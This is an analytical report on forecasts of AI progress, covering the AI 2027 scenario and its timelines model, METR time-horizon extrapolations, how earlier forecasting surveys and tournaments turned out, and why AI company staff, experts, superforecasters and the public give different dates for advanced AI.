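If the first doubling of AI's time horizon takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 26 months, compared with 40 at a constant doubling time. Infinitely many doublings take 40 months, so on this superexponential curve AI can do tasks of any length by then, whatever its time horizon is today. If today's horizon were 1,000 times shorter, AI would need about 20 doublings instead of ten to reach the same level. That would delay the date by 40 months at a constant doubling time, but by only nine months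 on the superexponential curve. The forecast date can therefore depend more on the assumed curve than on the measured time horizon.

Lifland had already released a revised model that month, but titotal wrote that most of the objections still applied to it. The authors replied that the critique didn't overturn their main conclusion that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, and they challenged others to build a better model. But in July 2025 they moved their median a year and a half later, and in December they replaced a published curve because they had generated it incorrectly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

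Past data can't show whether growth will speed up, because the main reason to expect a speedup is that AI will do more of the research. That argument is reasonable, but a model based on it should calculate the effect of AI's help instead of building the acceleration into a curve. The group's next model does calculate this effect, although it still allows for a superexponential curve.

### The AI Futures Model, step by step

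The new model, published at the end of 2025, centers on a milestone called the Automated Coder. AI reaches this milestone when the leading AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This can happen without any actual layoffs, because the definition concerns feasibility rather than adoption.

The original version of the model forecasts the milestone in four steps:

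1. The authors estimate how METR's time horizon rises with effective compute, the measure from METR's pilot that combines computing power and better algorithms.
2. They choose the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need and read off the effective compute that goes with it.
3. They simulate the growth of effective compute from more chips, more researchers and AI's help with coding. The milestone arrives when effective compute reaches the required level.
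4. After that, AI's research taste also improves, and the simulation continues until AI can replace human researchers and then experts in every other mental task.

The feedback happens in the third and fourth steps. The model combines the coding labor of human engineers and AI agents into one total. More labor speeds up the search for better algorithms, which raises effective compute, so the next agents can take over more of the coding. Since August 2026 the model has also included the time developers need to train a new system before benefiting from a better algorithm. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

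The AI 2027 forecasting model uses a range for each quantity rather than a single value. It runs many simulations with different values from those ranges to produce a probability for every date.

### A simple extrapolation from time horizons

A version of the model without feedback shows how much the forecast depends on two of its inputs. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, taken as 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 500-fold, which takes almost exactly nine doublings (2⁹ is 512). At four months each, the doublings take 36 months, which gives April 2029 if the four-hour estimate is for April 2026.

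| Doubling time | Automated Coder needs one year of work | Automated Coder needs three years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | April 2029 | October 2029 |
| 4.5 months | August 2029 | March 2030 |
| 5.5 months | May 2030 | February 2031 |
| 7 months | July 2031 | June 2032 |

Tripling the required horizon adds only about 1.6 doublings, or six months in the top row. A longer doubling time delays every doubling, so going from four months to seven adds more than two years. Starting from three hours, the figure the Forecasting Research Institute gave for the same model, would add less than two months to any date in the top row.

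The shape of the curve matters as much as either input. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the first date in the table would move from April 2029 to April 2028. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing only the parameter for this effect could move the predicted date of the Automated Coder in the full model from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has eight parameters instead of 33, so it is easier to see what drives the result, but it may leave out something important.

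### Measuring the speed-up instead

By August 2026 the authors shared some of these doubts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the milestone would arrive in May 2028.

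The starting point is the weak part of this method. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although it thought those figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at 4 on average. With the same doubling time, the forecast is April 2030 for a starting uplift of 1.04 and September 2027 for one of 4.

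The authors also extrapolate the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo was struck that his forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three himself, and the authors acknowledge they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

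### How the authors' dates moved in 2026

| Median date for the Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Not given |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Not given |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the first change. METR had revised its measurements and added new models, and the time horizon was growing faster than the forecasters had thought. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the table of simple extrapolations, his two changes bring the date forward by 22 months, from February 2031 to April 2029,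 but his actual median moved by about a year and a half.

Only the change in doubling time came directly from measurements. The required horizon was a matter of judgement both before and after the update. A forecaster who lowers it after each impressive new model may count the same progress twice.

*AI 2027* also serves as a forecasting tool. Its team estimates how fast AI is progressing compared with the story and stretches the remaining timeline to match. In August they put the pace at 70–90% of the story's, and a pace of 75% would bring the Automated Coder in mid-2027. This method assumes that a single pace can describe every kind of progress. The blog Second Thoughts objected to an earlier estimate of 65% because uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level, while benchmark scores and data center construction had raised the average. The objection was serious because uplift drives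 the feedback loop. A member of the team replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the revenue in the story.

The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasters were. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The AI Futures Project clarified that these forecasts are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments. Its earlier forecasts had been unclear about this.

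### The November revision

Less than three months later, the authors changed their forecasts much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. With such a system, a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top human experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028.

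Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning for the 80% figure.

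Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which they say is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The size of that lead depends on how they convert the numbers. If algorithms still provide half of all progress, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires a multiplier of 2.4, which the story reaches around January 2027, so the lead would be only about two months. Across METR's range, the same method gives multipliers from about 1.5, which the story reaches in early 2026, to just over 4, which it reaches in March 2027. METR's range is therefore too wide to show whether AI research was ahead of the story or behind it.

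The new evidence also counted against the model, which had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November, even with Kokotajlo's August inputs. The authors then kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is a standard way to update a forecast, but it relies on a small group of simulations that were unlikely under the model. If the model underestimated the speed-up because its structure is wrong, those simulations may also be wrong about what happens next. The authors had not found a firm explanation, but most of their simpler extrapolations gave dates in the second half of 2027, and the latest gave mid-2028.

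In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the cause of the speed-up and its implications. METR ruled out extra computing power for training as the main cause, but not extra computing power for experiments. Doubling the computing power for experiments could speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 without any more help from AI. Tadepalli also doubts explanations that assume AI makes each researcher seven times as fast, because they imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up about 40% of their colleagues to keep using its latest models instead of an older one. Tadepalli calculates that this is consistent with a speed-up factor of only about 1.3.

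Tadepalli also objects that faster AI research may not necessarily lead quickly to AI that can do everything else, because data from other fields may be hard to collect. METR's report provides no evidence on that step, so it supports the forecast of an AI that can do AI research much better than that of an AI that outperforms experts in every field.

Naam questions the time horizons themselves. He estimates that AI succeeded 80% of the time on real research tasks only when they would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI, or nine minutes at Google. He calculates that extrapolations from benchmarks overstate these lengths by a factor of 33 to 41. At a doubling time of four months, a factor of 33 would delay a forecast by about 20 months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would delay the forecast further. The size of this correction is disputed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often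 do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the gap between METR's tasks and typical work inside AI companies at only a factor of two or three.

Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should become shorter. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### A story compared with scenarios for a panel

Anyone who writes a story with dates has to explain how one event leads to another. To write that AI doubles the speed of research by the end of 2026, they have to decide who has the chips, which tasks AI does and what still slows researchers down. Readers can then check each step as its date passes. LEAP's panelists, however, could give the rapid scenario a probability without deciding whether AI would do AI research. The panel won't judge which scenario came closest until the end of 2030.

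A story can't show how likely it is to come true. If it has five main steps, each with a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a 17% chance of happening. Adding details makes the story less likely, though they may make it seem more convincing. Lifland described this trade-off in the AXRP interview and said that vaguer statements are more likely to be true. *AI 2027* also presents only one pace of AI progress, and neither of its endings shows a world in which AI stalls in 2026.

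Unlike AI 2027, the scenarios given to panels cover slow progress as well as fast, and dozens or hundreds of people estimate how likely each one is. But they don't describe the path AI development takes, and the economists' explanations of their growth forecasts showed that people given the same scenario can imagine very different progress after 2030.

Researchers could combine the two methods by asking a panel how likely each step of a story is, assuming the previous step has happened. METR came close to this in its pilot, when it asked about a threefold acceleration both with and without AI that outperforms human researchers. A longer chain of such questions would show at which step the panel stops believing the story, which can't be learned from an overall probability or from the story itself.

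## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Most of the dates in these surveys are too far off to check, but forecasters have also answered questions about 2025 and 2026. On those, AI has usually done better than the typical forecaster expected, most of all in mathematics. A few forecasts, including parts of *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams for four months and tried to change one another's minds. They made their last changes by 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

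The first 38 of the 172 questions have now closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability that each group gave to the results AI actually achieved on four tests:

| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
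| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. By the Brier score, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, the experts' forecast of 8.6% scores 0.84 and the other forecast, of 2.3%, scores 0.95. The experts were less wrong, but a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

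Events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times, so one surprise proves little. Four in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, but they are not independent, because language models were improving on all of these tests together.

The participants overestimated progress in some technologies other than AI, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as the machines actually did.

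Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical superforecaster or expert did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute's explanation is that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but there is no sign that the median beat the trend rule.

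### A coding test and a Millennium Prize problem

LEAP's experts made a similar mistake three years later. In Wave 4, in late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026, but GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The benchmark's problems keep changing, so later scores could be lower, but the Forecasting Research Institute says the outcome can no longer fall below 33%. Some panelists did expect fast progress, and a quarter of the superforecasters forecast at least 60% by 2030.

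In 2025 LEAP's panel also gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude.

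The proof filled about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that members of the Lean community checked it within a day. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the right statement, and separate programs then checked the proof. The Clay institute hasn't decided whether to award him the prize, because it wrote the rules before AI could do such work.

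A forecast of 60% for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.16, which looks respectable, but the score doesn't measure how surprising the timing was. If the chance was the same every year, 60% over 15 years means about 6% a year, and a roughly 8% chance of the event happening by the end of 2026. The chance would have reached 50% around 2036, ten years too late.

### Time horizons

Forecasters have often used METR's time horizons to make predictions about software. LEAP's panelists did so in April and May 2026, and *AI 2027* did so a year earlier. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revised her forecast after less than two months. In a 2025 forum thread, tdo's *tdko's Shortform*, readers compared the *AI 2027* scenario with new results.

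| Forecast | Made | Target date | Forecast value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, score on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | April 2025 | About August 2025 | 85% | About 75% |
| *AI 2027*, 80% time horizon on its accelerating curve | April 2025 | End of 2025 | 4 hours | 1.5 hours in April 2026 |
| Cotra, 50% time horizon | January 2026 | End of 2026 | 24 hours | Up to 27 hours in November |
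| Cotra, 50% time horizon, revised | March 2026 | End of 2026 | Over 100 hours | Up to 27 hours in November |
| LEAP's experts, 80% time horizon | April–May 2026 | End of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes in May |

The median superforecaster on LEAP predicted 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public predicted 3 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's forecast and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months left in the forecast period.

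By November AI had probably passed all three forecasts. The 27-hour figure comes from METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which measured the horizon at a 50% success rate on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In 2025 GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, about 5.5 times its 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Dividing 27 hours by the same ratio would put the best 80% horizon in November at about five hours, though the ratio may not hold for newer models or for the new tasks.

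Cotra's first forecast was good and her second far too high, if the November figure is about right. She revised her forecast because Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, up from five hours for the best model in January. The 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement could hardly justify such a large revision by itself. She also relied on cases in which AI agents had written a web browser or a compiler, which would each take a person weeks or months, but those tasks were unusually well specified. Cotra doubted that METR could build a test long enough to check her new forecast.

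The outcomes are also only estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever the method, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 27 hours could mean anything from 12 to 62. Depending on the true value within that range, the forecasts from LEAP's experts and from Cotra in January could each have been too low or too high, but 100 hours is outside the range.

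*AI 2027* predicted faster progress in its first year than actually occurred. SWE-bench Verified scores were only about 81% at the end of 2025, and by May 2026 the 80% time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, hadn't reached four hours. The scenario did better on the speed of AI research, where some of its critics were too cautious. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2 times, although the bottom of its range was also 1.3.

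### The AI Digest survey for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 people about the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and the website AI Digest publicised it through social media and a newsletter. Epoch AI describes the typical respondent as a junior AI professional. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than ESPAI's respondents did.

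| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is an expert's reference solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
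| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right overall, with one overestimate and two clear underestimates. The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect, but OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best score from 2% to 24%. That was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. The overall median was 40% because later respondents had seen o3.

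The forecast for Cybench was low partly because the organisers gave 35% as the best score so far, not knowing that US government testers had measured 45% with another OpenAI model. Some respondents also thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

Respondents also started from an outdated revenue figure. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. Respondents underestimated how much customers would pay for AI over the next twelve months, even though they expected it to transform the world within a few years.

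They made the opposite mistake about public opinion. A few respondents forecast more than 5%, and some of them expected job losses and growing safety concerns to make AI a major public issue.

Survey respondents also forecast OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise to "high". In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues said nobody could settle the question because OpenAI had replaced its rating system. Epoch AI now counts the rise as having happened, because GPT-5.2 seems to meet the old standard.

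Epoch AI suggests that respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate.

### ESPAI's tasks by late 2026

None of the dates that ESPAI's 2023 respondents forecast for individual tasks has passed, so AI has either achieved a task early or still has time to achieve it. The missed dates came from the 2016 round.

| Task | Even-odds date, 2023 round | Position in late 2026 |
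|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code | By 2028 | Achieved |
| Build a website that takes payments | By 2028 | Almost certainly achieved, since agents have built larger programs |
| Fine-tune a language model | By 2028 | Probably achieved, since RE-Bench includes a similar task |
| Find and patch a security flaw | By 2033 | Probably ahead of schedule, judging by Cybench |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 2035 | Open |
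| Write a best-selling novel or story | By 2033 | Open |
| Fold laundry | By 2033 | Open |
| Wire a new house | 2040 | Open |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2045 | About 19 years early |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 2050 | About 24 years early |

The mathematics forecasts were the furthest off. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) says that AI has helped solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September. ESPAI's version of the task allows no human help, whereas Alpöge steered Claude towards a promising approach. But OpenAI's model, which proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in October, seems to have needed little steering. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company gave it about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The task also only has to be feasible, and it would now be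 hard to argue that it isn't.

The respondents got the order wrong as well as the dates. They thought solving a famous mathematical problem would take AI ten years longer than wiring a house. AI solved one in about three years, less time than they had predicted for folding laundry. A likely reason is that a computer can check a proof. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, and this works best where software can check an answer immediately.

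No similar check can show whether a novel will sell. In November 2026 Zvi, in *AI #196*, still called AI "remarkably bad" at writing. But a book can become a best-seller without suiting one blogger's taste, so AI could still write one sooner than forecast. Progress in software and mathematics also doesn't settle the forecasts for physical tasks, which need a robot that works as fast as a person.

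### Software ability beside the 2030 scenarios

In LEAP's slow scenario, AI at the end of 2030 can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all jobs that take up to five days. On METR's tasks, AI has a 50% horizon of 27 hours, meaning it is expected to succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person that long. That is more than three times the eight hours in the slow scenario, so if METR's tasks were freelance jobs, AI would have passed the slow level four years early.

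AI would still be well short of the moderate level. Five working days are 40 hours, and "almost all" implies a success rate above 80%. The horizon at 80% was perhaps five hours, three doublings short of 40. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so the 80% horizon would reach 40 hours in about 11 months if the trend continued.

However, METR's tasks differ from freelance jobs. Every task in the suite is self-contained and fully specified, and a program marks the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled people to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve showing how an AI model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the rate is 50% or 80%.

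METR found that AI agents did much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In real work, a client may leave out half the requirements, change the rest and then reject code that passes every test because nobody could maintain it. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks don't involve interacting with other people or agents, seldom limit resources and rarely include penalties for mistakes.

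The tasks resemble freelance work in one respect, which is that the people METR pays to do them start with no knowledge of the project, like a new contractor. An employee who knows the code would often be faster, so the human times overestimate how long the work would take in an ordinary job but are about right for freelancers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents succeeded at real internal work. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks they completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded much more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing code for the systems that serve models to users (25%).

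By this measure AI hadn't reached the slow level, since it failed on most tasks of up to eight hours. The company's agents completed nearly half of the tasks that take around three hours, a length about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. But these tasks require knowledge of OpenAI's code and experiments, which probably makes them harder for AI than a typical freelance job. So AI's ability to do freelance work probably lies between the two measures, close to the slow level or above it. If success on the longer tasks kept rising by three percentage points a month, it would pass 50% in spring 2027, more than three years before the scenario's date.

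The scenarios also cover research and creative work, where AI's results are more uneven. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had AI models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

### Short-run accuracy and distant dates

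The Forecasting Research Institute found no sign in its 2022 tournament that the people who were best at short-run questions held particular views about the long run. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 closed questions and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The comparison doesn't prove that skill at short-run forecasting is irrelevant. Participants' scores were similar, and with only a few dozen questions, luck could explain most of the differences in accuracy. If it does, the scores can't correlate strongly with anything else, even if real skill would. The comparison was also about catastrophic risks, not dates for human-level AI.

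On the AI questions alone, the experts did better than the superforecasters, and they also expected AI to advance sooner. Their median date for "advanced AI", a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests, was 2046, while the superforecasters' was 2060. On average, the experts gave the four AI results 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who had trusted both groups equally, and who treated the four results as one surprise, should now put about 72% of that trust in the experts. Treating them as four independent surprises would raise this to 98%, which is far too high because the same language models caused most of them. Even the 72% applies only to forecasts of AI test scores, and nobody knows how well skill at predicting those carries over to predicting a date in the 2040s.

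The AI Digest survey suggests that skill at forecasting benchmark scores may not carry over well to forecasting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents who expected HLMI before 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, but they were no more accurate. People who agree about benchmarks can also disagree about HLMI. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects human-level AI to take decades because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

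A forecaster may also give conflicting answers about the long run, and a good short-run record can't show which answer to believe. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. As a group, they gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100.

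The forecasting questions that have closed are also mostly about mathematics, code and other work that a computer can grade. The date of HLMI or FAOL depends on the tasks AI masters last, so a forecaster could have predicted every benchmark result correctly and still be decades wrong about when AI will master robotics or management.

More of the tournament's questions close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which would hardly help anyone choose between the two groups' later dates.

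## Why groups of forecasters give different dates

In 2025 the heads of the leading AI companies mostly predicted human-level AI before 2030. A year later LEAP's median expert put AGI at 2050. Murphy and colleagues collected the leaders' public statements and summarise their dates as 2026 to 2029, but the statements are looser than that range suggests:

- In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI that was broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027.
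- The same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.
- In December 2024 Elon Musk of xAI thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025, and perhaps all humans by 2027 or 2028.
- In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave five to ten years, possibly the lower end. That means 2030 to 2035, which is outside the range.

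The first date Musk predicted passed without AI reaching that level. Later statements are no more cautious. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, writing in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", though he gave no year.

Staff at one of these companies hold similar views. In August 2026 Anthropic polled its employees and commissioned a survey of US adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded and 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

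| Group | When asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of AI companies | December 2024 to August 2025 | Human-level or better AI, mostly between 2026 and 2029 |
| Anthropic staff | August 2026 | 91% expect AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 |
| US adults | August 2026 | 39% expect the same |
| Authors at AI venues (ESPAI) | December 2024 | Even odds of HLMI by 2042 and of FAOL by 2098 |
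| LEAP's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI in 2047, if the panel recognises it before 2100 |
| LEAP's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI in 2050, on the same condition |
| Economists (Karger and colleagues) | October 2025 to February 2026 | 14% chance that "rapid" will be a panel's most common verdict on progress to 2030 |

The 91% and 39% are shares of people, not probabilities. If every employee had thought the discovery 60% likely and every other adult 45% likely, the surveys could have shown 100% and 0%. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the full report, notes that the other adults could also answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% chose that answer, depending on the question, and the analysis excluded them. Employees could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports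 that the public's figure rose from 39% to 44% in a repeat survey in September.

### Do insiders know something?

Anthropic's employees and other adults mostly agree about what AI can do today, but they differ about what it will do soon. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of each group thought current AI could design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. Nine in ten employees expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of adults. Employees' greater knowledge of AI may not explain this gap, because one would expect it to change how they rate today's AI too.

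Privileged access could still explain the gap, because insiders may know more about how fast AI is improving even if they agree with everyone else about its present level. TecnoAndroid goes too far in taking that agreement as a sign that access can't explain it. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, which relays a Business Insider report, notes that staff have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models before their release.

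People with more experience of AI tend to expect more from it. The survey listed eight tasks, ranging from routine e-mails to a Nobel-level discovery. Among Americans who had never used AI, 28% expected it to manage at least seven of the eight by 2030, compared with 56% of those who regularly used it at work and 96% of Anthropic's staff. Some of this difference may arise because people who expect a lot from AI have more reason to use it.

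On average, US workers expected AI to be able to do 28% of their own work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75%. Americans in computing, engineering and science who regularly used AI expected 40%, so roughly matching the two groups by occupation and AI use closes only about a quarter of the gap.

LEAP's results also count against a general insider advantage. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists in pairs on every question with a clear link to AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance. Industry professionals therefore didn't stand out as optimists, nor economists as sceptics. But the industry group had fewer than 60 people, so the comparisons could easily miss a moderate difference. Most people in that group also may not have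 worked with unreleased models.

### When the groups mean different things

The company heads and LEAP's panel give different dates partly because they were forecasting different things. Amodei's "almost all humans at almost all things" allows exceptions. LEAP's AGI has to succeed in every mainly non-physical occupation and be on sale at a limited price, and most of the panel has to agree that it exists. An AI system could meet Amodei's description in 2028 and still fail LEAP's for years because it fell short in one occupation.

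Differences in wording can't explain all of the disagreement, because some forecasts conflict however they are read. In August 2025, Musk agreed with a post predicting that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. LEAP's median expert instead expected the number of US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with the 6.8% implied by the recent trend.

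Anthropic's staff and the public answered mostly the same questions, so wording explains even less of the gap between them. Wording matters more in comparisons across surveys, as the gap between ESPAI's dates for HLMI and FAOL showed.

### Who joins, and what they gain

People who run AI companies have an incentive to predict fast progress, because investors value those companies largely for what their products may do later. Employees share some of that incentive. Selection could also make employees' forecasts earlier, even if everyone answers honestly, since a person who expects AI to transform the world is more likely to take a job at Anthropic than someone who thinks AI is overrated.

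Some answers in the staff poll don't sound like marketing. According to IT之家, most employees expected US unemployment, then 4.2%, to exceed 12% in 2030, while most American workers expected about 8% or less. This suggests the employees believed what they told the pollsters, although they may have come to believe it by spending every day among people who already did. Asking new recruits before they start and again a year later would help show whether employees held these beliefs before joining or formed them at work.

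Superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned the title on questions that resolved before a contest ended, where predicting little change often scores well. This might explain why Murphy and colleagues found them slightly more cautious than experts in 2025. But their caution can't be fixed, because by spring 2026 they gave an earlier date for AGI than the experts did.

These differences between groups are small compared with the variation within them. Across LEAP's questions about AI progress, a randomly chosen expert forecasts faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, ignoring ties, and faster progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 55% of the time. The public even gave the rapid scenario a higher average figure than the experts did, 26% compared with 23%.

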